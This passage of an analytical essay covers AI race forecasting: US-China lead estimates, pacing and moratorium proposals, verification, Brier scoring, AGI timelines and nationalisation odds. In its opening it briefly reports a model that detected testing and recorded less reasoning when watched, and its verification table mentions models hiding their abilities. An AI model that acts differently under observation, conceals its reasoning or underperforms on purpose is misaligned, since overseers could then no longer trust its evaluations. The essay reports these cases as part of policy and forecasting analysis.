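**Capability thresholds** delay the leader for as long as its safety work takes. A company that spent three months meeting a threshold would lose up to three months of its lead. The effect also depends on where the threshold is set, which Altman and Brockman do not specify. A strict test of monitorability might stop companies immediately. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers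 could not say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

The objection is strongest against a full moratorium that binds only the United States. On the figures in the example above, China would match the best American model nine months after work stopped. It would then have no newer American model to learn from. Without such help, China would have needed about 15 months to reach the same level, so its progress might stop for a while before it moved ahead. A six-month unilateral moratorium would probably preserve the American lead, but a two-year one would probably end it.

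The United States could lose its lead during the moratorium and regain it afterward, because American companies would still own far more chips than Chinese companies. But if whoever is ahead at the critical moment gains a decisive strategic advantage, even a temporary Chinese lead would be a disaster for the United States. People who think such an advantage is unlikely can accept a much longer moratorium.

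### Where the argument could fail

ChinaTalk's case depends on the true size of the American lead, which nobody outside the companies can see. Its nine-month estimate allows for unreleased American models but assumes that Chinese companies release theirs quickly. If a slowdown led Chinese companies to hold back their best models too, Washington might believe it was nine months ahead when it was only five.

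New Chinese chips could also narrow the compute gap. If China doubled its compute while US companies gave up half of theirs, the ratio would fall to 4 to 1, and the observed lead would shrink to about 3.3 months even if distillation recovered only half.

If tighter export controls cut off all the compute that China rents or smuggles, they would offset about 2.4 of the 3.3 months that US companies would lose by halving their own compute. This is a good argument for combining the two policies, as Amodei wants, but it assumes near-perfect enforcement. The controls would also give Beijing another reason to develop its own chips.

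The most serious counterargument is that China may stop depending on American advances. The case for holding back new American models for longer depends on Chinese companies losing something when those models arrive later. If they have learned to generate their own training data and run reinforcement learning themselves, they will lose very little. Coding is the most worrying example. ChinaTalk argues that this is where Chinese companies have drawn most on American models and are closest to the American frontier. A model that writes good software can help to build its successor, so a follower that has already copied this skill might need less help with the rest.

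Even so, the compute advantage would remain if the rival were independent. A longer hold would then leave the real lead roughly unchanged instead of increasing it, as in the first row of the table. An independent rival is a greater problem during a moratorium, because it could keep advancing after reaching the American level.

### Protecting the leaders, containing China or doing nothing

Some critics think established companies want rules to keep out competitors. In October 2025, before the pacing proposals, David Sacks accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of pursuing a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025) replied in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Clark and Amodei sincerely believe what they say about the danger.

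Sincere people can propose rules that help their own company, so the content of the rules is better evidence than the motives of the people proposing them. Audits and risk assessments take a larger share of a start-up's revenue than of Anthropic's, and a limit on progress at the frontier could protect the companies already there. But a waiting period before using a much more capable model for research mainly burdens the leaders. thezvi also quotes passages in which Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for the harm they cause. A company that wanted only protection would be more likely to ask for a single weak federal law and immunity from lawsuits. Lawmakers could address much of the objection that the rules favor established companies by applying them only above a high level of capability.

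Chinese critics see pacing as a way to contain their country. Alberto's newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that China dismissed Amodei's September proposal as a "Cold War playbook". It also quotes Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, calling the proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

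The charge has some basis, since Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States denies it chips. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that an agreement would keep China behind the United States. The charge applies less to the parts of the plan that slow only American companies, since those would give China a chance to catch up. Washington could make the offer more attractive by relaxing some chip controls in return for inspections, but it would then give up part of the compute advantage that lets it slow down without falling behind.

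Other critics expect the promises to have little effect. Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the delay to its training run because nobody outside saw the original date. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. The company also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable, but it exempted safety work and decides for itself which work qualifies.

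OpenAI's proposal is even weaker on enforcement. According to Diario TI, it names nobody to check compliance and sets no penalty for a company that breaks the rules. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that both companies went on releasing advanced models after calling for a slower pace. Those releases are a good reason to give more weight to binding rules than to statements of support. They do not prove bad faith, however, because pacing as Amodei defines it allows progress to continue.

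### What verification would have to detect

Each version of a slowdown requires inspectors to find something different.

| Version | What inspectors would have to detect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on compute | Undeclared chips, including rented ones, and secret training runs | The same chips also serve customers |
| Limits on automated research | AI agents working on the next model's capabilities | Safety research can look almost the same |
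| Longer holds | The date when training finished, and any use of the model inside the company | Only the release is public |
| Capability thresholds | A model that is stronger than its reported test results | The developer or the model may hide its ability |
| Full moratorium | Any training of a stronger model, including by governments | One hidden project is enough to break it |

Checking most of the items in the table requires access to a company's records and staff, because a data centre reveals little from outside. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators could read training logs, compare planned and actual start dates, and ask engineers what their agents are doing. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, but thezvi reports that the companies have not given them full employee-like access, partly to protect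 trade secrets.

Thresholds also need a measurement that companies cannot easily manipulate. According to Diario TI, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. A neutral tester could solve part of the problem by running every company's model on the same secret text, but would still need a separate test of what a model can do with hours to reason and use tools.

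In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed an earlier scheme in which developers pause if a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. This trigger is easier to check than a general promise to be careful, provided the companies agree on the tests beforehand. The scheme also depends on honest testing, but a company that expects a bad result has a reason to test less thoroughly.

The closer the rivals are, the better the inspectors must be. If inspectors had a 20 percent chance each month of noticing a secret training run, they would catch a three-month run about 49 percent of the time and a six-month run about 74 percent of the time. Missing a three-month run would probably not erase a nine-month American lead over China, but it could easily change which American company is ahead. An agreement among American companies may therefore need stricter inspection than one between the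 two countries, though it would be far easier to arrange. Chinese companies have not offered to admit American evaluators, and American companies would be just as reluctant to admit Chinese ones.

### What would make a slowdown more or less likely

A law would be the strongest evidence for a slowdown. A bill in Congress that included a waiting period or the power to block a training run would be stronger evidence than another letter, especially if it had sponsors from both parties. Alberto reports that Donald Trump rejected Amodei's call in September, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". A change in Trump's position would make every version of a slowdown more likely, except perhaps a full moratorium.

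Company behaviour provides earlier but weaker evidence. A forecaster should raise the probability of a voluntary slowdown if OpenAI or Google delays a training run to match Anthropic's delay, or if embedded evaluators publicly confirm when Anthropic's pretraining began. Agreement on a numerical threshold would be stronger evidence than agreement that thresholds are a good idea. The probability should fall if Anthropic ends its delay in January because a rival has moved ahead, or if a company refuses evaluators access to its training records. Another serious incident could raise or lower the probability. The July attack led to pauses and calls for restraint, but an attack that officials blamed on China would probably make them less willing to slow down.

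The forecaster also needs evidence about how risky a slowdown would be. OpenAI's and Anthropic's defences against distillation partly test how much China depends on American models. If the Chinese lag grows well beyond six or seven months during 2027, that dependence is one likely reason, although the tighter rules on renting chips could have the same effect. If the lag stays the same despite both obstacles, Chinese companies are probably more independent than ChinaTalk assumes, and a long American pause would be riskier than its figures indicate.

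## Putting probabilities on the forecast and scoring it

Nobody can score the statement "the United States and China are racing to AGI", because it has no date and no agreed test. A forecaster has to turn it into questions that each have a date, a measure and a judge, and then give each one a probability.

### Questions that can fail

A forecaster could reword "The United States will stay ahead" as "On 31 December 2028, will a US company's model have the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index?" The forecaster still has to decide whether a tie counts and which index to use if Epoch stops publishing this one.

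State control is harder to define. *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized*, a set of prediction-market questions, has separate rules for "soft" and "hard" nationalisation, and the hard version starts from majority ownership by the federal government. The rules also list the evidence that counts, such as company filings, congressional records and reports from reputable news agencies. If the answer is unclear on 1 January 2030, the judge may wait up to 30 days and must answer no if it is still unclear. A secret takeover might therefore count as a no, though forecasters know this in advance.

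*Long list of AI questions* suggests a "resolution council", a group to make subjective judgments where fixed rules would not work. It also defines a "leading lab" as one that has, in the past two years, carried out a training run within two orders of magnitude of the largest ever. That definition is measurable but too broad for a forecast about who is first, since it would include a company that used a hundredth of the leader's compute.

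A badly worded question can waste forecasters' effort. Barnett (2023) asked users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, about a US government assessment of existential risk from AI before 2025. The question resolved as "Ambiguous", so we can't use it to judge who forecast well.

### One forecast, two branches

Suppose a forecaster sees a 30 percent chance of a deliberate slowdown. They think the United States would keep its lead with probability 0.7 under a slowdown and 0.85 without one. With these invented numbers, the overall chance that it keeps the lead is:

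0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.805

If the chance of a slowdown doubles to 60 percent, the result is:

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.76

The total falls by 4.5 points because the two branches differ by only 15 points, so more research into whether a slowdown will happen would barely change this forecast. The forecaster should ask why the United States might lose its lead without a slowdown, which accounts for 10.5 of the 19.5 points of risk in the first calculation. They should also check the 0.7 used for the slowdown branch. If the most likely slowdown were a long moratorium that bound only American companies, 0.4 might be more realistic. The total would then be 0.715 with a 30 percent chance of a slowdown and 0.58 with a 60 percent chance.

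The same slowdown matters much more for a forecast about dates. Suppose AI has a 60 percent chance of surpassing the best human AI researchers in 2027 without a slowdown and a 10 percent chance with one. Raising the chance of a slowdown from 30 to 60 percent cuts the overall probability from 45 to 30 percent.

A policymaker should be careful with the 0.7, because conditional forecasts do not measure cause and effect, a known flaw described in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. For example, Washington might be more willing to slow down when the American lead is large, in which case the United States would often be ahead after a slowdown because of its existing lead rather than the slowdown. Astral Codex Ten also reports that specialised AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier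 found that the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions.

A Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. A forecast of 0.805 scores 0.04 if the United States keeps its lead and 0.65 if it does not, while a forecast of 0.76 scores 0.06 or 0.58. If 0.76 were the true probability, showing reliably that it was the better forecast would take more than a thousand similar, independent questions. Larger disagreements are easier to judge. If two people give an event a 60 percent and a 5 percent chance, their respective scores are 0.16 and 0.90 if it happens, and 0.36 and 0.0025 if it does not.

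### Dates for AGI

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has published some of the earliest dates. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast when a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their simplest method starts with how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were that AI had doubled coding speed, that the extra speed was doubling every five months, and that AI could replace the engineers once it made coding 20 times as fast. The extra speed would have to grow from 1 to 19:

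log₂(19) × 5 ≈ 21 months

That gives May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the project derived from surveys of Anthropic's employees, the date would be November 2027.

In the same update, the authors decided to forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This separates the technical question from the political one, but readers who quote only the date leave out the condition.

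Three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if there was no substantial deliberate slowdown. It defines this as roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. The main reason for the forecast was that METR had found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed and attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Even the most aggressive version of the project's own model had given less than a 4 percent chance of AI having so large an effect by November.

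Lifland and colleagues used several methods, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Most of the methods rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's reports about its own work, so they are not independent. If the estimate and the reports turn out to be too high, most of the dates will be too early.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* instead forecasts when more than half of its panelists will agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that this happens before 2100 and, if it does, a median year of 2050. Because the 2050 median is conditional, the overall chance by 2050 is roughly 40 percent rather than 50.

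*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025), a report from RAND and the Centre for Future Generations, calls 2030 to 2040 "or potentially earlier" a plausible window for AGI. It gives no probability for that window, so an arrival in 2029 or 2045 would not prove it wrong. It also cites a Metaculus forecast from late 2024 that used a demanding definition of AGI, which included robotics. *My AI Opinions*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a co-author of *AI 2027*, gives later dates than that scenario.

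| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Treatment of competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | Assumes no substantial slowdown |
| Metaculus, late 2024 | AGI, including robotics | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2031 | Left to each forecaster |
| Astral Codex Ten, 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 | No separate estimate |
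| Negele and colleagues, 2025 | AI that matches people at most economically useful cognitive work | 2030–2040 or earlier | Rivalry discourages companies from pausing investment |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | Median 2050, if before 2100 | Left to each forecaster |

Different definitions explain some of the spread in the dates. Some of the rest comes from competition, because the AI Futures Project excludes the possibility of a slowdown from its forecast, while most of the others include it in a single number. Averaging the dates would therefore combine forecasts of different things.

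### Odds of nationalisation and agreements

Forecasts of state control vary just as widely. The broadest study, *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* by Anderson-Samways and Delaney, drew on six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. The participants saw data on who had led past innovations such as the computer and the atomic bomb, then made estimates, discussed them and revised them. Metaculus has one question on whether a nationalised organisation will build the first AGI and another, *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?*, on takeovers of existing companies. Octagon AI tracks a prediction market on the subject.

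| Event | Probability | Who forecast it |
|---|---|---|
| The first AGI comes from a nationalised organisation | 12% | 69 Metaculus users, December 2024 |
| A US government project builds the first advanced AI researcher, if one is built in the US by 2035 | 34% | 11 workshop participants |
| The US government controls an AI company or project before 2030 | 40% | Prediction market, June 2026 |
| "Hard" nationalisation of any frontier company before 2030 | 40% | 2 Metaculus users |
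| "Soft" nationalisation of any frontier company before 2030 | 75% | 2 Metaculus users |

The last two rows provide almost no evidence about the future because only two people answered, but they show how much the definition of nationalisation can change the estimate. In the workshop, the experts averaged 40 percent and the professional forecasters 28 percent, with an overall interval of 11 to 61 percent. A forecaster who needs a single figure could start near one third, but should treat anything from a tenth to a half as reasonable.

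Past innovations are a weak guide to who will control the first AGI. *Will the US government control the first AGI?* calculates how often the US government controlled major innovations in the past, but warns that this base rate ignores today's competitors, including the Chinese government. Rivalry could raise or lower the probability, because fear of China might persuade the US government either to take over a company or to leave successful companies alone.

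CFR surveyed 350 foreign policy experts, who considered a deal between the United States and China the most likely route to binding rules, though not necessarily a likely one. More than 80 percent expected AI governance to be fragmented. In Shapira's interview *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, the founders of the security firm Gladstone AI argue that a treaty has no chance because the Senate would have to ratify it. They expect Trump and Xi to negotiate directly, but only after an AI disaster that kills many people.

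The chance that the US slows AI development by law depends partly on the number of votes available in Congress. A bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House (Wiblin, *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives from January 2027. If every Democrat voted for a slowdown that Donald Trump vetoed, at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives would have to join them to override the veto. A forecaster who gives such a law a high probability should be able to explain where those votes would come from.

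### How fast reality has followed "AI 2027"

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, compares actual progress with what the group's scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted for the same period. Overall, it put progress at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on the coding test SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the actual figure was only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, above the forecast of $18 billion.

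That figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the fifteen quantitative predictions concerned compute, so the project averaged by category to keep compute from dominating the result. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75 percent. Some of the grades also rest on estimates that the authors have since revised. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, one author explained that a very low grade for how much AI speeds up research mostly reflected a lower estimate of the starting point.

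By August 2026 the AI Futures Project thought events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's speed. In November it estimated that AI's contribution to the speed of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. Forecasters should therefore score every dated version of a forecast, since the latest one is always closest to the evidence.

In an earlier forecast, a 2021 essay, Kokotajlo predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He was right about the policy, but it came in October 2022, nearly two years earlier than he predicted. He also expected a wave of AI propaganda, which did not appear.

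### The claims about rivalry, secrecy and the state

The pace of AI progress is weak evidence of whether a race forecast was right. The table compares specific claims from *AI 2027* and Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* with events up to December 2026.

| Claim | Source | Evidence by December 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top US company is 3–9 months ahead of its US rivals | *AI 2027* | 0–2 months | Wrong |
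| China's best models are about six months behind | *AI 2027* | About seven months | Right |
| China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 | *AI 2027* | No sign of it | Wrong |
| The top US company is secure against crime syndicates and insiders | *AI 2027* | Companies cannot reliably contain their own agents | Mostly wrong |
| China steals the best US model in early 2027 | *AI 2027* | Suspicion, but no public proof | Not yet due |
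| China's leaders recognise the importance of AGI | *Situational Awareness* | A higher priority, but not a formal goal | Partly right |
| China could outbuild the United States | *Situational Awareness* | US companies have about 16 times the compute | No deadline |
| Chinese chips are good enough | *Situational Awareness* | Shortages have delayed releases | Doubtful |
| China could steal American methods | *Situational Awareness* | Much distillation, but theft is unproven | Unresolved |
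| The US government starts some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | *Situational Awareness* | Pressure and informal licensing, but no project | Not yet due |

Both works predicted the companies' behaviour more accurately than the governments'. *AI 2027* was nearly right about how far China would lag, but it expected one dominant American company and a Chinese state that had already mobilised. Its authors concede that they would probably have heard by August if Beijing had merged the country's AI projects.

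The evidence on espionage is suggestive at best. Zvi reports in *AI #190* that OpenAI caught an employee planting a physical bug, but that does not show who was behind it. Wiblin considers it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing model weights. Chinese companies are still looking for American chips. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that restricted Nvidia processors were found in at least two Chinese data centres, which weakens the claim that domestic chips are good enough.

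Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government project may be the hardest to grade. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes an unpublished Trump administration framework that works as a de facto licensing system for AI models. A lenient judge might count a tighter version of it as "some form of" project, while a strict judge would require public money and government managers. Aschenbrenner's claim that China "could" catch up by building and stealing cannot be scored as wrong, because it only states a possibility.

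### How good stories make bad forecasts

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but specific ones give people something to test even if they are unlikely. If a story has six steps, each 80 percent likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a 26 percent chance. The general danger the story describes may still be much more likely, since other routes can lead to it.

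A scenario's date is easy to misread in the same way. According to AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), 2027 was the team's most likely single year for superhuman AI, not its median. A forecaster who gives 2027 a 20 percent chance, and every other year less, considers it the most likely year but still sees an 80 percent chance that superhuman AI won't arrive that year.

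Vague wording makes a forecast hard to prove wrong. A reader of the *AI 2027* grades complained that the scenario had models updated "frequently" without saying how often. Even a careful survey can misreport its forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what share of its panel would choose each of three descriptions of AI progress by 2030, then reported the answers as probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that an expert could be certain that 23 percent of the panel would choose "rapid progress" and also certain that the majority would not. A comment on *Introducing LEAP* notes that the institute later corrected its wording.

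Forecasters with a stake in the result need a different check. Negele and colleagues note that company leaders have incentives to predict AGI soon, but also see upcoming models before anyone else. Company leaders' record is mixed. Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single person in 2025 was mostly false, according to *2025 in AI predictions*. Outsiders make mistakes too, and in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute says it thinks its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The AI Futures Project also has a stake because it grades its own scenario, so an independent judge would make the grades more convincing.

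Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a dated prediction but says a more precise one with intermediate steps would have been better. Those steps matter most when a forecast might change what people do. Lifland and colleagues, for example, made a forecast but urge companies to pause before it comes true. If the companies did, nobody would learn whether the forecast had been right. A prediction about how fast AI research will be moving in spring 2027 could still be scored before any pause began.

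The forecaster also has to define in advance what counts as a slowdown, or any missed date can be blamed on one. Anthropic's six-week delay to its next training run is an obvious test of the definition. A rule might void the forecast only if a law or agreement stops at least two of the three leading American companies from training stronger models for three months or more before the end of 2027. Under that rule, Anthropic's delay alone would not count, and the forecast would still get a bad score if 2027 ended without a superhuman AI researcher.
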